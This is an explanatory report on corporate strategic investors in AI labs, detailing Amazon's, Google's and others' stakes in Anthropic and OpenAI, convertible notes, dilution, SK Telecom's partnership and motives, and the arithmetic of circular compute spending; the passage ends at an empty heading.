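# Corporate partners as investors in AI labs: motives, influence and regulation

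## Who owns stakes in AI labs and how the stakes are built

Frontier labs train AI models that are among the most capable in the world. This work costs billions of dollars, much of it due before a model has earned anything, so the labs sell stakes to raise money. Some buyers are funds that want only a return. Others are companies that already do business with the lab, such as cloud providers that rent it computers or phone companies that build its models into their services. By late 2026, Amazon and Google together owned more than a quarter of Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. Microsoft had long been the largest corporate shareholder in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

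A corporate partner is an operating company that has a commercial agreement with a lab, as a customer, supplier or distributor. If it also owns part of the lab, it is a strategic investor. The stakes covered here are all minority stakes, meaning less than half of a company's shares. It can be hard to tell a strategic investor from a fund. SoftBank, a Japanese group with a large stake in OpenAI, runs investment funds, but it counts as a strategic investor because it also runs a mobile network and has joint ventures with OpenAI.

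Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising about $91.6bn from the public at $83 a share and another $26.0bn from seven of its suppliers in a simultaneous private sale (Anthropic, 2026). US securities law required it to publish a prospectus and its main contracts first, so many terms the parties had kept private are now public.

### One company in several roles

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon, for example, has several roles, and the parts of the company that fill them may have different interests in Anthropic. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with rented chips through its cloud business. It also runs a marketplace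 where other firms buy Claude through their Amazon accounts, and it keeps a fee on each sale. Elsewhere in the company, engineers build Nova, Amazon's own family of models, which competes with Claude.

Google's position is much the same, with its Gemini models as the rival product. Lichtenberg reports that distribution through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026. Supplying a lab can matter just as much to the investor. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10bn of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

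Other strategic investors have fewer roles. SK hynix and Micron make memory chips and have no frontier model to sell. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, first invested in Anthropic in 2023 as a partner on AI for telecoms. Several investors back more than one lab. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the investors hold

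Before a lab lists on a stock exchange, investors usually buy preferred shares. If someone buys the company, or it closes down, holders of preferred shares get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. Suppose an investor pays $100m for a tenth of a lab, and a buyer later takes over the whole lab for $300m. Ordinary shares would bring the investor $30m, but the usual form of preference lets it take $100m instead. If the price were $5bn, the investor would convert to ordinary shares and collect $500m. Preferred shares normally convert to ordinary ones when a company lists, which ends the protection. Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic converted in this way in November 2026.

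A non-voting share gives its holder a claim on value but no vote on ordinary company matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its non-voting Class N stock as identical to its exchange-listed Class A stock except in voting and conversion. Class N shares generally become Class A shares, with one vote each, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The restriction therefore depends mainly on who holds the shares. Amazon cannot vote its stock, but most potential buyers could if Amazon sold it to them.

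A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares. If the lab does well, the holder can convert at a price set long before; otherwise, the holder remains a lender with a claim ahead of the shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, found from the final prospectus that Amazon's notes carry $6.2bn of principal and convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 a share. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the two conversion prices as about $2.09 and $5.05, depending on the year of the loan. At the listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's claim was worth about $152.8bn.

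Amazon has turned only a small part of that claim into stock. The contract stops conversion once Amazon reaches 12% of Anthropic, and Amazon chose not to waive the limit for the listing. About 293 million shares came into being in November. The remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter as room under the cap opens up, or Anthropic repays them in cash when they fall due. (Amazon already owns more than 12% of the shares in existence, so the contract presumably measures the cap against a wider count.)

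The seven suppliers in the private sale had a different deal, in which they promised a sum of money rather than a number of shares. Google's $10bn would have bought 135.1 million shares at $74, the price in the preliminary filing according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At $83 it bought 120.5 million. A higher price meant fewer shares for Google and made Amazon's fixed number of shares more valuable.

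Investors also release money in stages, which headlines about AI deals often omit. In April 2026 Amazon committed another $25bn to Anthropic on top of an earlier $8bn. According to InterCapital, only $5bn of the new money was due immediately, with up to $20bn to follow as the two companies reached milestones. By the listing, Amazon had invested about $18bn of the $33bn total, on Lichtenberg's figures. The remaining $15bn matches the unused balance that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites from Amazon's July quarterly report.

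The milestones are partly secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts Anthropic filed in October, Google can tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets and the units. One of the contracts provides financing but no cash. Under it, the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42bn of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on leased equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter.

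### Dilution

Dilution is the shrinking of an owner's percentage stake when a company issues new shares to others. Suppose a lab has 100 shares and a partner owns 20 of them, or 20%. If the lab sells 25 new shares to someone else, the partner still has 20 shares, but out of 125, so its stake falls to 16%. The partner's holding may still gain value. If the shares were worth $10 each before and the new buyer pays $15, the holding has gone from $200 to $300.

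Anthropic's final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Within two days of the listing, the banks running the sale used their option to buy 147 million additional shares from Anthropic, which diluted those stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

An investor's percentage stake depends on whether the count includes shares that could still be created from convertible notes and employee stock options. Amazon held 14.6% of the Anthropic shares that existed right after the listing, before the banks' extra purchase. If Amazon alone converted everything it could, it would hold 23.6%. If all other promised options and awards also became shares, Amazon would hold about 19%, based on Cape Fear Advisors' total of 18.1 billion potential shares. The choice of count also explains why the same $83 share price gives a valuation of $1.1 trillion in one article and $1.5 trillion in another.

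### The main stakes in late 2026

Amazon's and Google's percentage stakes in Anthropic are based on the share counts in the final prospectus and include the extra shares bought by the banks. The figures for OpenAI and Mistral come from company announcements and filings from 2025 and early 2026, and later funding rounds may have diluted those stakes. Amazon's and Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI are estimates, calculated by dividing each company's investment by OpenAI's $852bn valuation in its early 2026 funding round. A dash marks a missing figure.

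| Investor | Other roles | Dates | Money promised | Money paid | Latest known stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In OpenAI** | | | | | |
| Microsoft | Cloud supplier, distributor, rival | From 2019 | $13bn | $11.6bn by September 2025 | About 27% (October 2025) |
| Amazon | Cloud supplier, rival | February 2026 | $50bn | $15bn first; $35bn subject to conditions | About 1.8% for the first $15bn |
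| Nvidia | Chip supplier | February 2026 | $30bn | — | About 3.5% for the full sum |
| SoftBank | Data-centre and sales partner | 2024–2026 | $64.6bn | About $34.6bn by December 2025; the rest due during 2026 | About 13% for the full sum |
| **In Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Amazon | Cloud and chip supplier, distributor, rival | 2023–2026 | $33bn | About $18bn | 14.5%, before its remaining notes |
| Google | Cloud and chip supplier, distributor, rival | 2023–2026 | Total unclear; $30bn can depend on revenue targets | About $33bn | 13.3% |
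| Microsoft | Cloud supplier, distributor, rival | 2025–2026 | Up to $5bn (2025) | $1bn at the listing | 0.09% from that purchase |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier | 2025–2026 | Up to $10bn (2025) | $10bn at the listing | 0.9% from that purchase |
| SK Telecom | Telecom partner | 2023–2026 | About $200m | About $200m | About 0.3% |
| NTT's venture arm | Part of a telecom group | — | — | — | — |
| Samsung | Chip supplier, customer | May 2026 | Reportedly billions of dollars | — | — |
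| SK hynix | Memory supplier | May 2026 | Reportedly billions of dollars | — | — |
| Micron | Memory supplier | 2026 | $1bn at the listing | $1bn | 0.09% from that purchase |
| **In Mistral** | | | | | |
| ASML | Customer; makes chip-making machines | September 2025 | €1.3bn | €1.3bn | About 11% (September 2025) |

The gap between the two money columns is widest where the investor also sells to the lab. Nvidia is the clearest example. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's chips. The letter did not bind Nvidia to the full sum, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30bn. AMD, a rival chip maker, has promised Anthropic up to $5bn under a hardware supply agreement and paid $2.5bn of it at the listing.

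Nvidia reported an agreement in 2025 to invest up to $10bn in Anthropic, and in November 2026 it bought exactly $10bn of shares. Cape Fear Advisors treat the purchase as fulfilling that agreement, but they say this link is their own inference. The small percentages for Microsoft and Micron cover only the shares these companies bought at the listing and exclude any earlier purchases.

Korean companies' stakes are harder to determine, except for SK Telecom's. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO*, puts that stake at about 38.6 million shares, worth around $3.75bn at the end of the first day's trading. Samsung and SK hynix joined Anthropic's $65bn funding round in May 2026, but the announcement did not include how much each had paid. Some companies invest indirectly. LG, the electronics group, bought into Anthropic in 2023 through a venture arm, a subsidiary that invests in young companies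 on the parent's behalf. The internet company Naver put money, reportedly about 10 billion won ($7.5m), into an outside venture fund that invested in Anthropic.

The amount a company invests is a poor guide to the size of its stake. ASML's €1.3bn bought about 11% of Mistral, while Nvidia's $10bn bought less than 1% of Anthropic. Google has paid Anthropic nearly twice as much as Amazon has but owns slightly less of it, even before Amazon converts the rest of its notes. Much of the difference is due to when each investor fixed its price. Amazon settled the terms of its notes in 2023 and 2024, at a few dollars a share, whereas Google invested nearly a third of its money at $83 a share.

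## Why telecoms and other customers invest

Companies can pay to use Claude or ChatGPT without owning shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, but a few large customers invest anyway. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, is a useful case because it has been a partner and shareholder of Anthropic for more than three years, long enough to compare its hopes with the results.

### SK Telecom and Anthropic since 2023

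SK Telecom first invested in Anthropic through its Silicon Valley venture arm. In August 2023, SK Telecom itself invested another $100m while signing a partnership agreement with Anthropic. It told the Korean press that the purchase went "beyond a simple financial investment", according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Invests 100 Billion KRW in US Anthropic to Strengthen AI Competitiveness*.

SK Telecom and Anthropic agreed to build a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, for telecom companies. SK Telecom's *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic* lists customer service, marketing and sales among the model's uses, and Korean, English, Japanese and Spanish among its languages. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, would oversee the work.

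SK Telecom and Anthropic planned to fine-tune Claude, which means giving a finished model further training on material from a narrow field. According to Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023), SK Telecom's experts would comment on Claude's answers, and Anthropic would use the comments to train a custom version. General models often lack the details that call-centre staff need, such as the procedure for moving a phone number from one operator to another.

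SK Telecom also built versions on other models. In April 2024 it was using Claude, OpenAI's GPT and its own model, A.X, and planned to pick whichever suited each task, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom to deploy telecom-specialized LLM in June* (2024). The Claude version was in use in its customer centre by March 2025. During a call, it finds documents and suggests answers to the human agent. Afterwards, it summarises the conversation, sorts it by topic and lists the remaining tasks.

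Anthropic's *SK Telecom enhances customer support for millions of Koreans with Claude* reports that agents rated the quality of in-call answers 34% higher, with scores rising from 3.3 to the mid-4s. The fine-tuned model gave 68% fewer low-quality answers than ordinary Claude, and its work after calls reached about 89% of the quality of a human agent's. These are a seller's figures about a customer that is also a shareholder, and fine-tuning does not account for all of the improvement, since SK Telecom had also added its own document-search system. Still, the project produced a working tool, which many AI partnerships of 2023 did not.

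The plan to share a model with other telecoms went less well. Shortly before the 2023 investment, SK Telecom had formed the Global Telco AI Alliance with Deutsche Telekom, Singtel of Singapore and e& of the United Arab Emirates, and SoftBank joined later. In June 2024 the five signed a joint-venture agreement to develop a telecom language model, which SK Telecom's chief executive still called the venture's core project in March 2025. The venture launched at the end of 2025 as Syntelligence AI, with $37.5m in funding. TelecomTV's *Five major telcos pump $37.5m into AI venture* (2026) describes the venture's first products as a scam-call detector and a voice assistant that greets callers. Neither is the general telecom model the founders had announced, and there is no sign that either uses Claude.

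SK Telecom bought more Anthropic shares in the first half of 2026, as part of the lab's $65bn funding round. In June, SK Telecom's new chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, told reporters in Tokyo that the company got the chance to invest again because it had been an early investor. Jung also said that continuing the partnership mattered more than any profit from a stock-market listing (안, 2026, *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것"*).

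By then the partnership extended well beyond call centres. In July the two companies signed a memorandum on building a data centre in South Korea that would draw about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the project goes ahead, Anthropic could become SK Telecom's customer.

### What the stake is worth

SK Telecom paid around $204m for its holding in Anthropic, according to 성 (2026), in *[특징주] SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*. The holding consisted of 3,860,330 shares until Anthropic split each one into ten in September 2026. At the first-day close of $97.17 a share, it was worth $3.75bn, about 18 times what SK Telecom had paid.

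That average hides a large difference between the early purchases and the late one. 전 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*, found from SK Telecom's half-year accounts that the 2026 purchase cost 139.9bn won, or about $92m at June's exchange rate. 성 (2026), in *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*, puts the number of shares at 157,189 before the split. The same article gives a slightly lower cost, 133.9bn won, but the accounts add up only with the higher figure. Subtracting this purchase from the totals gives an estimate for the earlier shares.

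| When bought | Shares after the split | Approximate cost | Cost per share | Value at $97.17 | Value ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 37.0 million | $112m | $3.02 | $3.60bn | 32 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.6 million | $92m | $58.50 | $153m | 1.7 |
| All | 38.6 million | $204m | $5.28 | $3.75bn | 18 |

Nearly half of the money went into the 2026 purchase, which brought only 4% of the shares. The early price of about $3 a share is close to the average price of $3.37 at which Amazon can convert its notes.

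SK Telecom's holding is still only about 0.3% of Anthropic, or 0.2% counting all the shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. It could own slightly more shares than this. Some Korean reports estimated 40 million, on the theory that its early preferred shares were protected against dilution and so converted into extra ordinary shares. SK Telecom has not confirmed this, and said in February 2026 that confidentiality clauses kept it from disclosing its exact stake.

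SK Telecom also could not turn the $3.75bn into cash straight away. Early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell their shares. The exact terms of SK Telecom's lock-up are confidential, but an analyst at Yuanta Securities expected it to end in mid-May 2027.

SK Telecom's plans after that are unclear, and its statements have shifted. In June Jung said there was no plan to sell for the time being, because the company was in no financial difficulty and still had work to do with Anthropic. In late October 정 (2026), in *[앤스로픽, 상장] SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조..."지분 매도 없다. 협력 목적 커"*, reported that SK Telecom would not sell because it held the shares largely for cooperation. On 4 November the chief financial officer, Park Jong-seok, was more open to a sale. 안 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] SKT "AIDC 2029년 가동 목표⋯5G SA는 12월 상용화"*, quotes Park as saying that the decision would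 depend on possible business links with Anthropic, market conditions and the money SK Telecom needed for growth. Any proceeds could go to AI data centres and other long-term investments, in whatever way most benefited shareholders.

Journalists interpreted the November statement differently. Lee wrote that SK Telecom was weighing a sale, while 전 cited an industry source who said that no sale was under review. Both can be true, since a company can set out its criteria for a sale before it starts considering one. But cooperation, previously the reason to keep the shares, was now one of three considerations. Because a lock-up was probably in force until May, neither statement committed SK Telecom to much.

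### Which motives needed shares

A customer like SK Telecom may invest in an AI lab for at least seven reasons: a customised model, the right to resell the lab's products, early access to new models, the chance to learn from the lab, a hedge against being left behind, standing in its home country, and financial return. SK Telecom had some reason to want all of these, but it is hard to show that it needed to own shares to get most of them.

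SK Telecom received a customised model from Anthropic, but it also built a telecom version of GPT, apparently without owning any part of OpenAI. Customers could later fine-tune Claude through Bedrock, the Amazon service that rents out AI models. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *SK Telecom improves telco-specific Q&A by fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude models*, a copy of an Amazon post, describes SK Telecom doing this. The investment in Anthropic may have bought SK Telecom a head start in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and a custom Claude was harder to get, and it may also have bought Kaplan's time. By 2025, companies with no stake could buy the same kind of product.

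Resale looks weaker still. ITPro's *SK Telecom to invest $100m in Anthropic* reported that the two companies planned in 2023 to create a model and share it with selected telecoms. No published term gives SK Telecom an exclusive right to sell Claude in South Korea or a share of the revenue from other operators. If SK Telecom hoped to become the telecom industry's main reseller of Claude, it has not done so.

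Early access to models is a more plausible motive. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. SK Telecom had a pressing use for it, since a hacking incident had helped to cut its operating profit by 41% in 2025. The company had dropped an earlier attempt to join, but tried again in June. *SK Telecom Moves to Join Anthropic's 'Glasswing' Security Consortium* (Ko, 2026) reported that industry observers thought its standing as an investor would help. SK Telecom was admitted within days.

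Many organisations that owned no part of Anthropic were also given access. Anthropic added about 150 participants in early June, and South Korea's internet security agency joined at about the same time as SK Telecom. The White House soon asked Anthropic to withdraw SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied at once despite the company's stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites WIRED. SK Telecom denied having such ties.

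Outsiders can't easily observe what an investor learns from a lab. SK Telecom's engineers presumably learned a good deal about fine-tuning and testing from working with Anthropic, and could apply some of it to A.X. But under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, knowledge went mainly from SK Telecom's experts into a version of Claude. If SK Telecom had mostly wanted to learn how to build models, it could have spent the $100m on hiring people instead.

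Investing as a hedge makes more sense. In 2023 a phone company could not know whether AI labs would become its suppliers, take over parts of its business, or fade away. SK Telecom hedged by developing A.X, using GPT and buying part of Anthropic. It was still hedging in late 2026, when it was putting its own model into its consumer assistant and office tools. Unlike a supply contract, shares give a phone company a little of the labs' profit if the labs capture most of what AI earns in telecoms. *앤트로픽 상장에 투자자도 '잭팟'···SKT 지분 5조원, 아마존·구글은 479조원* (유, 2026) estimates that SK Telecom's stake was worth about 5tn won at the first-day close, roughly nine times the company's operating profit of 552.3bn won in the third quarter of 2026.

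SK Telecom has also gained some standing at home, which is a softer benefit. South Korea's president was present when Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the data-centre agreement in San Francisco in July. Anthropic had also named SK Telecom as a local partner when it signed an agreement with the South Korean science ministry in June. It is doubtful how much of this came from the shares. *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026) reports that the SK group reached agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business at the same event, and mentions no purchase of shares in any of them. SK's memory chips and building sites were probably enough to attract partners.

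The data-centre memorandum is also preliminary, and no contract specifying how much capacity Anthropic will use, or for how long, has been made public. In November, SK Telecom was negotiating with three or four global operators, possibly including Anthropic. It hoped to secure the first customers by mid-2027, with the centre opening in stages from late 2029.

SK Telecom played down financial return more than any other motive in its public statements, but financial return was where the investment did best. In the first half of 2026 alone, the company recorded a gain of almost 2tn won from revaluing its stake in Anthropic. Its share price nearly doubled between January and late August, as investors came to value the company partly for that stake. An analyst at Yuanta valued the stake at 4tn won and the whole phone and broadband business at 15tn won. On the morning after Anthropic listed, SK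 Telecom's shares fell by more than 8%, perhaps because investors could now buy Anthropic shares directly.

SK Telecom's large profit does not prove that it invested for profit. Few people in August 2023 expected Anthropic to be worth more than a trillion dollars three years later, and a fund with no interest in telecoms would have made the same gain on the same terms. The 2026 purchase is better evidence of the company's motives. SK Telecom already had its custom model and its working relationship with Anthropic, and the further $92m added very little to its percentage stake. Jung called the purchase a way to continue the partnership, but Anthropic was also widely expected to list within months, which made the shares attractive with or without a partnership.

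### SoftBank, ASML, LG and NTT

SoftBank, a much larger customer, said in February 2025 that it would spend $3bn a year on OpenAI's products across its group of companies. The two also announced a joint venture, half-owned by OpenAI, to sell a business version of those products to large companies in Japan. SoftBank's own businesses would use this version first, and the venture could pass on what they learned to later buyers. SoftBank therefore has a formal role in selling OpenAI's products, whereas SK Telecom never obtained such a role from Anthropic.

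Even so, SoftBank's investment makes sense mainly as a bet on the value of OpenAI and of the data centres the two are building together. It promised OpenAI $64.6bn, equal to more than 21 years of purchases at $3bn a year and far more than a customer needs to invest to get good service. SoftBank has also kept its place in the telecom alliance and helped to fund Syntelligence, so it still has options besides OpenAI.

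The customer motive is clearer at ASML, the Dutch maker of machines used to print advanced chips. When ASML invested in the French lab Mistral in September 2025, it also agreed to work with Mistral on using AI in ASML's products, research and operations. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises the lab on strategy and technology.

ASML may have bought 11% of Mistral, rather than just paying it for the same work, partly to help it survive. Chip makers run ASML's machines for many years, so if ASML builds Mistral's models into them, it needs Mistral to stay in business. Mistral is much smaller and less well funded than its American rivals, and ASML provided most of the €1.7bn it raised in that round. SK Telecom's $100m could not have done the same for Anthropic, which had much richer backers, and SK Telecom has no known seat on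 any Anthropic committee.

LG's experience suggests that a stake and a commercial relationship can develop almost separately. Its venture arm invested in Anthropic in 2023, but LG CNS, the group's IT services company, did not sign an agreement to adopt the business version of Claude until June 2026. LG CNS then extended it to other LG companies and to outside clients. Lee reports that in October LG CNS became the first Korean company to reach preferred-partner status in Anthropic's partner programme. That brought LG closer to being a reseller than SK Telecom is, though LG's investment seems to have been much smaller.

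The 2023 stake may not have led to LG CNS's work with Anthropic, because three years had passed and Claude had become a popular business product in the meantime. Samsung's IT services company, Samsung SDS, formed a similar partnership with Anthropic in July 2026, although Samsung Electronics had become a shareholder only two months earlier. Samsung SDS was to supply Claude to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies.

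Less is known about NTT, the Japanese telecoms group whose venture arm also owns Anthropic shares. Its likeliest motives are learning and hedging, because companies often use venture arms to make many small investments and see which technologies turn out to matter. In June 2026 NTT announced a $500m fund for new AI technologies with SK Telecom and Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, which fits this pattern. NTT's small stake does not seem to have brought it special treatment. SK Telecom was the only Asian mobile operator in Project Glasswing that month, although NTT owns Docomo, Japan's largest. It is unclear, though, whether NTT's venture arm already held its shares by then.

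### Telecoms without a stake

Deutsche Telekom is the closest available comparison with SK Telecom. In late 2023 the two companies agreed to develop a telecom language model, and they planned to work with Anthropic and with Meta, whose Llama models companies could download and adapt. Fulde's *SK Telecom and Deutsche Telekom develop LLM for telcos* mentions no investment by Deutsche Telekom in either lab. Deutsche Telekom would have received a model adapted to its own languages and customer service, much as SK Telecom did.

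The comparison has two weaknesses. Deutsche Telekom came to Anthropic through SK Telecom, so it may have benefited from SK Telecom's investment. The announcement also described only a plan, with a first version due in early 2024, and Deutsche Telekom may never have put a Claude-based model into service. SK Telecom's dealings with OpenAI are better evidence that a telecom could get a frontier model adapted to its needs without becoming a shareholder.

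SK Telecom's stake seems to have added little to the product the company used. It may have brought more attention from Anthropic's leaders in 2023 and a small advantage in joining Glasswing. SK Telecom's chief executive has openly credited only one privilege to the early investment, the invitation to invest again in 2026. The other benefit was financial, and nearly all of it came from shares bought before 2026.

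## Why cloud and chip suppliers invest, and how the money returns

Unlike SK Telecom, which buys from Anthropic, cloud and chip companies mostly sell to the labs, so when one of them invests in a lab, some of its money comes back as payment for computing. This is called circular spending.

Cloud companies want labs as long-term customers partly because years of promised purchases make it less risky to build data centres. Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, Trainium and TPUs, and a frontier lab that trains on them helps show that they can replace Nvidia's. In May 2026 Anthropic announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund.

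Another reason Nvidia invests in its buyers is that lenders often refuse to finance the full price of its chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Nvidia's investments help smaller cloud companies pay the rest.

### The cycle and its arithmetic

The cycle begins when a supplier pays cash for shares in a lab. The shares are an asset, so the payment does not reduce the supplier's profit. The lab also signs a compute commitment, a promise to buy a set amount of computing from the supplier, often over many years. As the supplier delivers the computing, it records the lab's payments as revenue and the chips, buildings and power as costs. If the lab later sells new shares to others at a higher price, the supplier records its stake at a higher value. Its reported profit can therefore rise from both the sales and the stake before it sells any shares.

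The supplier's net outlay is the money it is still missing after it has earned its profit on the lab's purchases:

net outlay = I(1 − s·m)

Here I is the sum invested, s is the share of it that returns as extra purchases, and m is the supplier's profit margin on those purchases. Suppose a supplier invests $10bn, s is 80% and m is 50%. The lab spends $8bn on computing that costs the supplier $4bn to provide. The supplier's $4bn profit reduces its net outlay to $6bn, and it still owns the shares it bought for $10bn.

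A margin of 50% is probably too high for a cloud company. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, earned $17.77bn of operating income on sales of $45.98bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That margin of about 39% would raise the net outlay in the example to $6.9bn. The margin is also an average over all AWS customers, and a buyer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated lower prices.

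The value of s is harder to estimate, because it should include only purchases that the investment caused. If the lab would have bought $5bn of computing from the same supplier anyway, only $3bn of the $8bn is extra. A purchase also adds little if the supplier could have sold the same capacity to someone else, which may well have been the case in 2026. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telling investors that customers take new capacity almost as soon as Amazon installs it. If so, Amazon's sales to Anthropic mostly displace sales to other customers, and s is close to zero for now. The investment would then have to pay off through the shares, or through purchases in later years when computing is easier to get.

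| What happens after a $10bn investment | s | m | Net outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab spends an extra $8bn | 0.8 | 0.5 | $6.0bn |
| The same, at AWS's average margin | 0.8 | 0.39 | $6.9bn |
| The lab would have spent $5bn of the $8bn anyway | 0.3 | 0.5 | $8.5bn |
| The lab would have spent all $8bn anyway | 0 | 0.5 | $10.0bn |
| The lab fails after spending an extra $4bn | 0.4 | 0.5 | $8.0bn |

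In the last case, the supplier loses as both a shareholder and a seller. It has spent a net $8bn on shares that are probably worthless, and it may have built data centres for orders that will never come, a cost the formula leaves out. It could rent the space to other customers, but perhaps at a much lower price, since a frontier lab is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak.

Purchases can also exceed the investment, which makes s larger than 1. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110bn with Amazon by April 2036, and Amazon had invested about $18bn by Anthropic's listing. At a margin of 39%, Amazon would earn back the $18bn from about $47bn of extra purchases, or 42% of the promised minimum, and would still own its stake. This calculation ignores the wait of up to ten years, but it suggests why a supplier might invest even if it doubted that the lab's shares would rise.

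### Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom

In April 2026 Google committed up to $40bn to Anthropic, with $10bn payable immediately and up to $30bn more if Anthropic met certain milestones (Nolan 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) gives more detail from the October prospectus. The $10bn bought non-voting preferred shares. Anthropic can request further money until December 2030, subject to conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies and to targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic has usually exceeded those targets, but if it falls short, Google can delay some of the money.

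Zinner puts this further money at up to $20bn, while the April reports gave $30bn. The reason for the difference is unclear. The amount falls by up to $10bn if Google uses an option to buy shares at the listing. Google bought $10bn of shares at the listing, so perhaps only $10bn remains.

Amazon put $10bn into Anthropic's preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). The remaining $15bn depends on computing capacity and becomes available in steps of $5bn. According to Cape Fear Advisors, each step opens when Amazon delivers an agreed amount of computing, and the offer ends in May 2029, 30 months after the listing. Anthropic can therefore draw on the money at about the time its bills for the new capacity begin, and late delivery by Amazon would delay both.

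Amazon can recover its older loans to Anthropic without receiving cash. Zinner explains that when the notes fall due, Amazon may deduct them from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

Money returns to the suppliers through separate contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum spending of $121.3bn with Google by July 2033, $110.0bn with Amazon and $44.9bn with Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and does not fix the breach, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

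The three minimums make up about 31% of the $895.4bn that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Some of its other commitments are much less binding. Zinner notes that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5bn with SpaceX's AI business, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

Broadcom's financing returns to the supplier most directly. Anthropic pays its chip rent with notes worth up to $42bn, so the money never leaves Broadcom. Rijo found that the contract allows no other use of the notes. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. With the interest added to the debt, $1bn of unpaid rent would grow in five years to about $1.56bn at 9% and $1.90bn at 13%.

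Broadcom gets a customer for its equipment and a claim to interest on the notes, but it has to wait for the cash. It has also guaranteed $29bn of the roughly $35bn owed by a separate company that bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could lose money on the notes and also have to pay that company's lenders.

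### OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and Amazon

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so less is known about its contracts. Nvidia agreed to invest $30bn in February 2026, and in July there were reports of a $600bn arrangement. The companies instead signed a guarantee of $105bn in August, according to *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026).

A guarantee is a promise to pay a debt or a bill if someone else fails to. It costs the guarantor little at first and lets the other party borrow on the guarantor's credit. A guarantee lets Nvidia sell its chips straight away, and Nvidia may never have to pay. If it does, OpenAI or its partners will probably be in trouble, and Nvidia's shares in OpenAI will be losing value too.

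Nvidia has supported many other buyers in the same way. By July 2026 it had disclosed up to $164.5bn of guarantees and other commitments for new data centres, some of which require it to pay landlords if tenants default. Its stakes in its customers were worth $99bn, up from about $7bn a year earlier.

Amazon has promised OpenAI $50bn, most of it conditional. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $248bn of computing contracts between Amazon and the two labs. If $110bn of that is Anthropic's minimum commitment, OpenAI's share is about $138bn. At AWS's average margin, Amazon would need about $129bn of extra purchases from OpenAI, nearly the whole contract, to earn back the full $50bn. Amazon's return on its OpenAI investment therefore depends more on the value of its shares than its return on Anthropic does.

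### How a stake's value reaches the investor's profit

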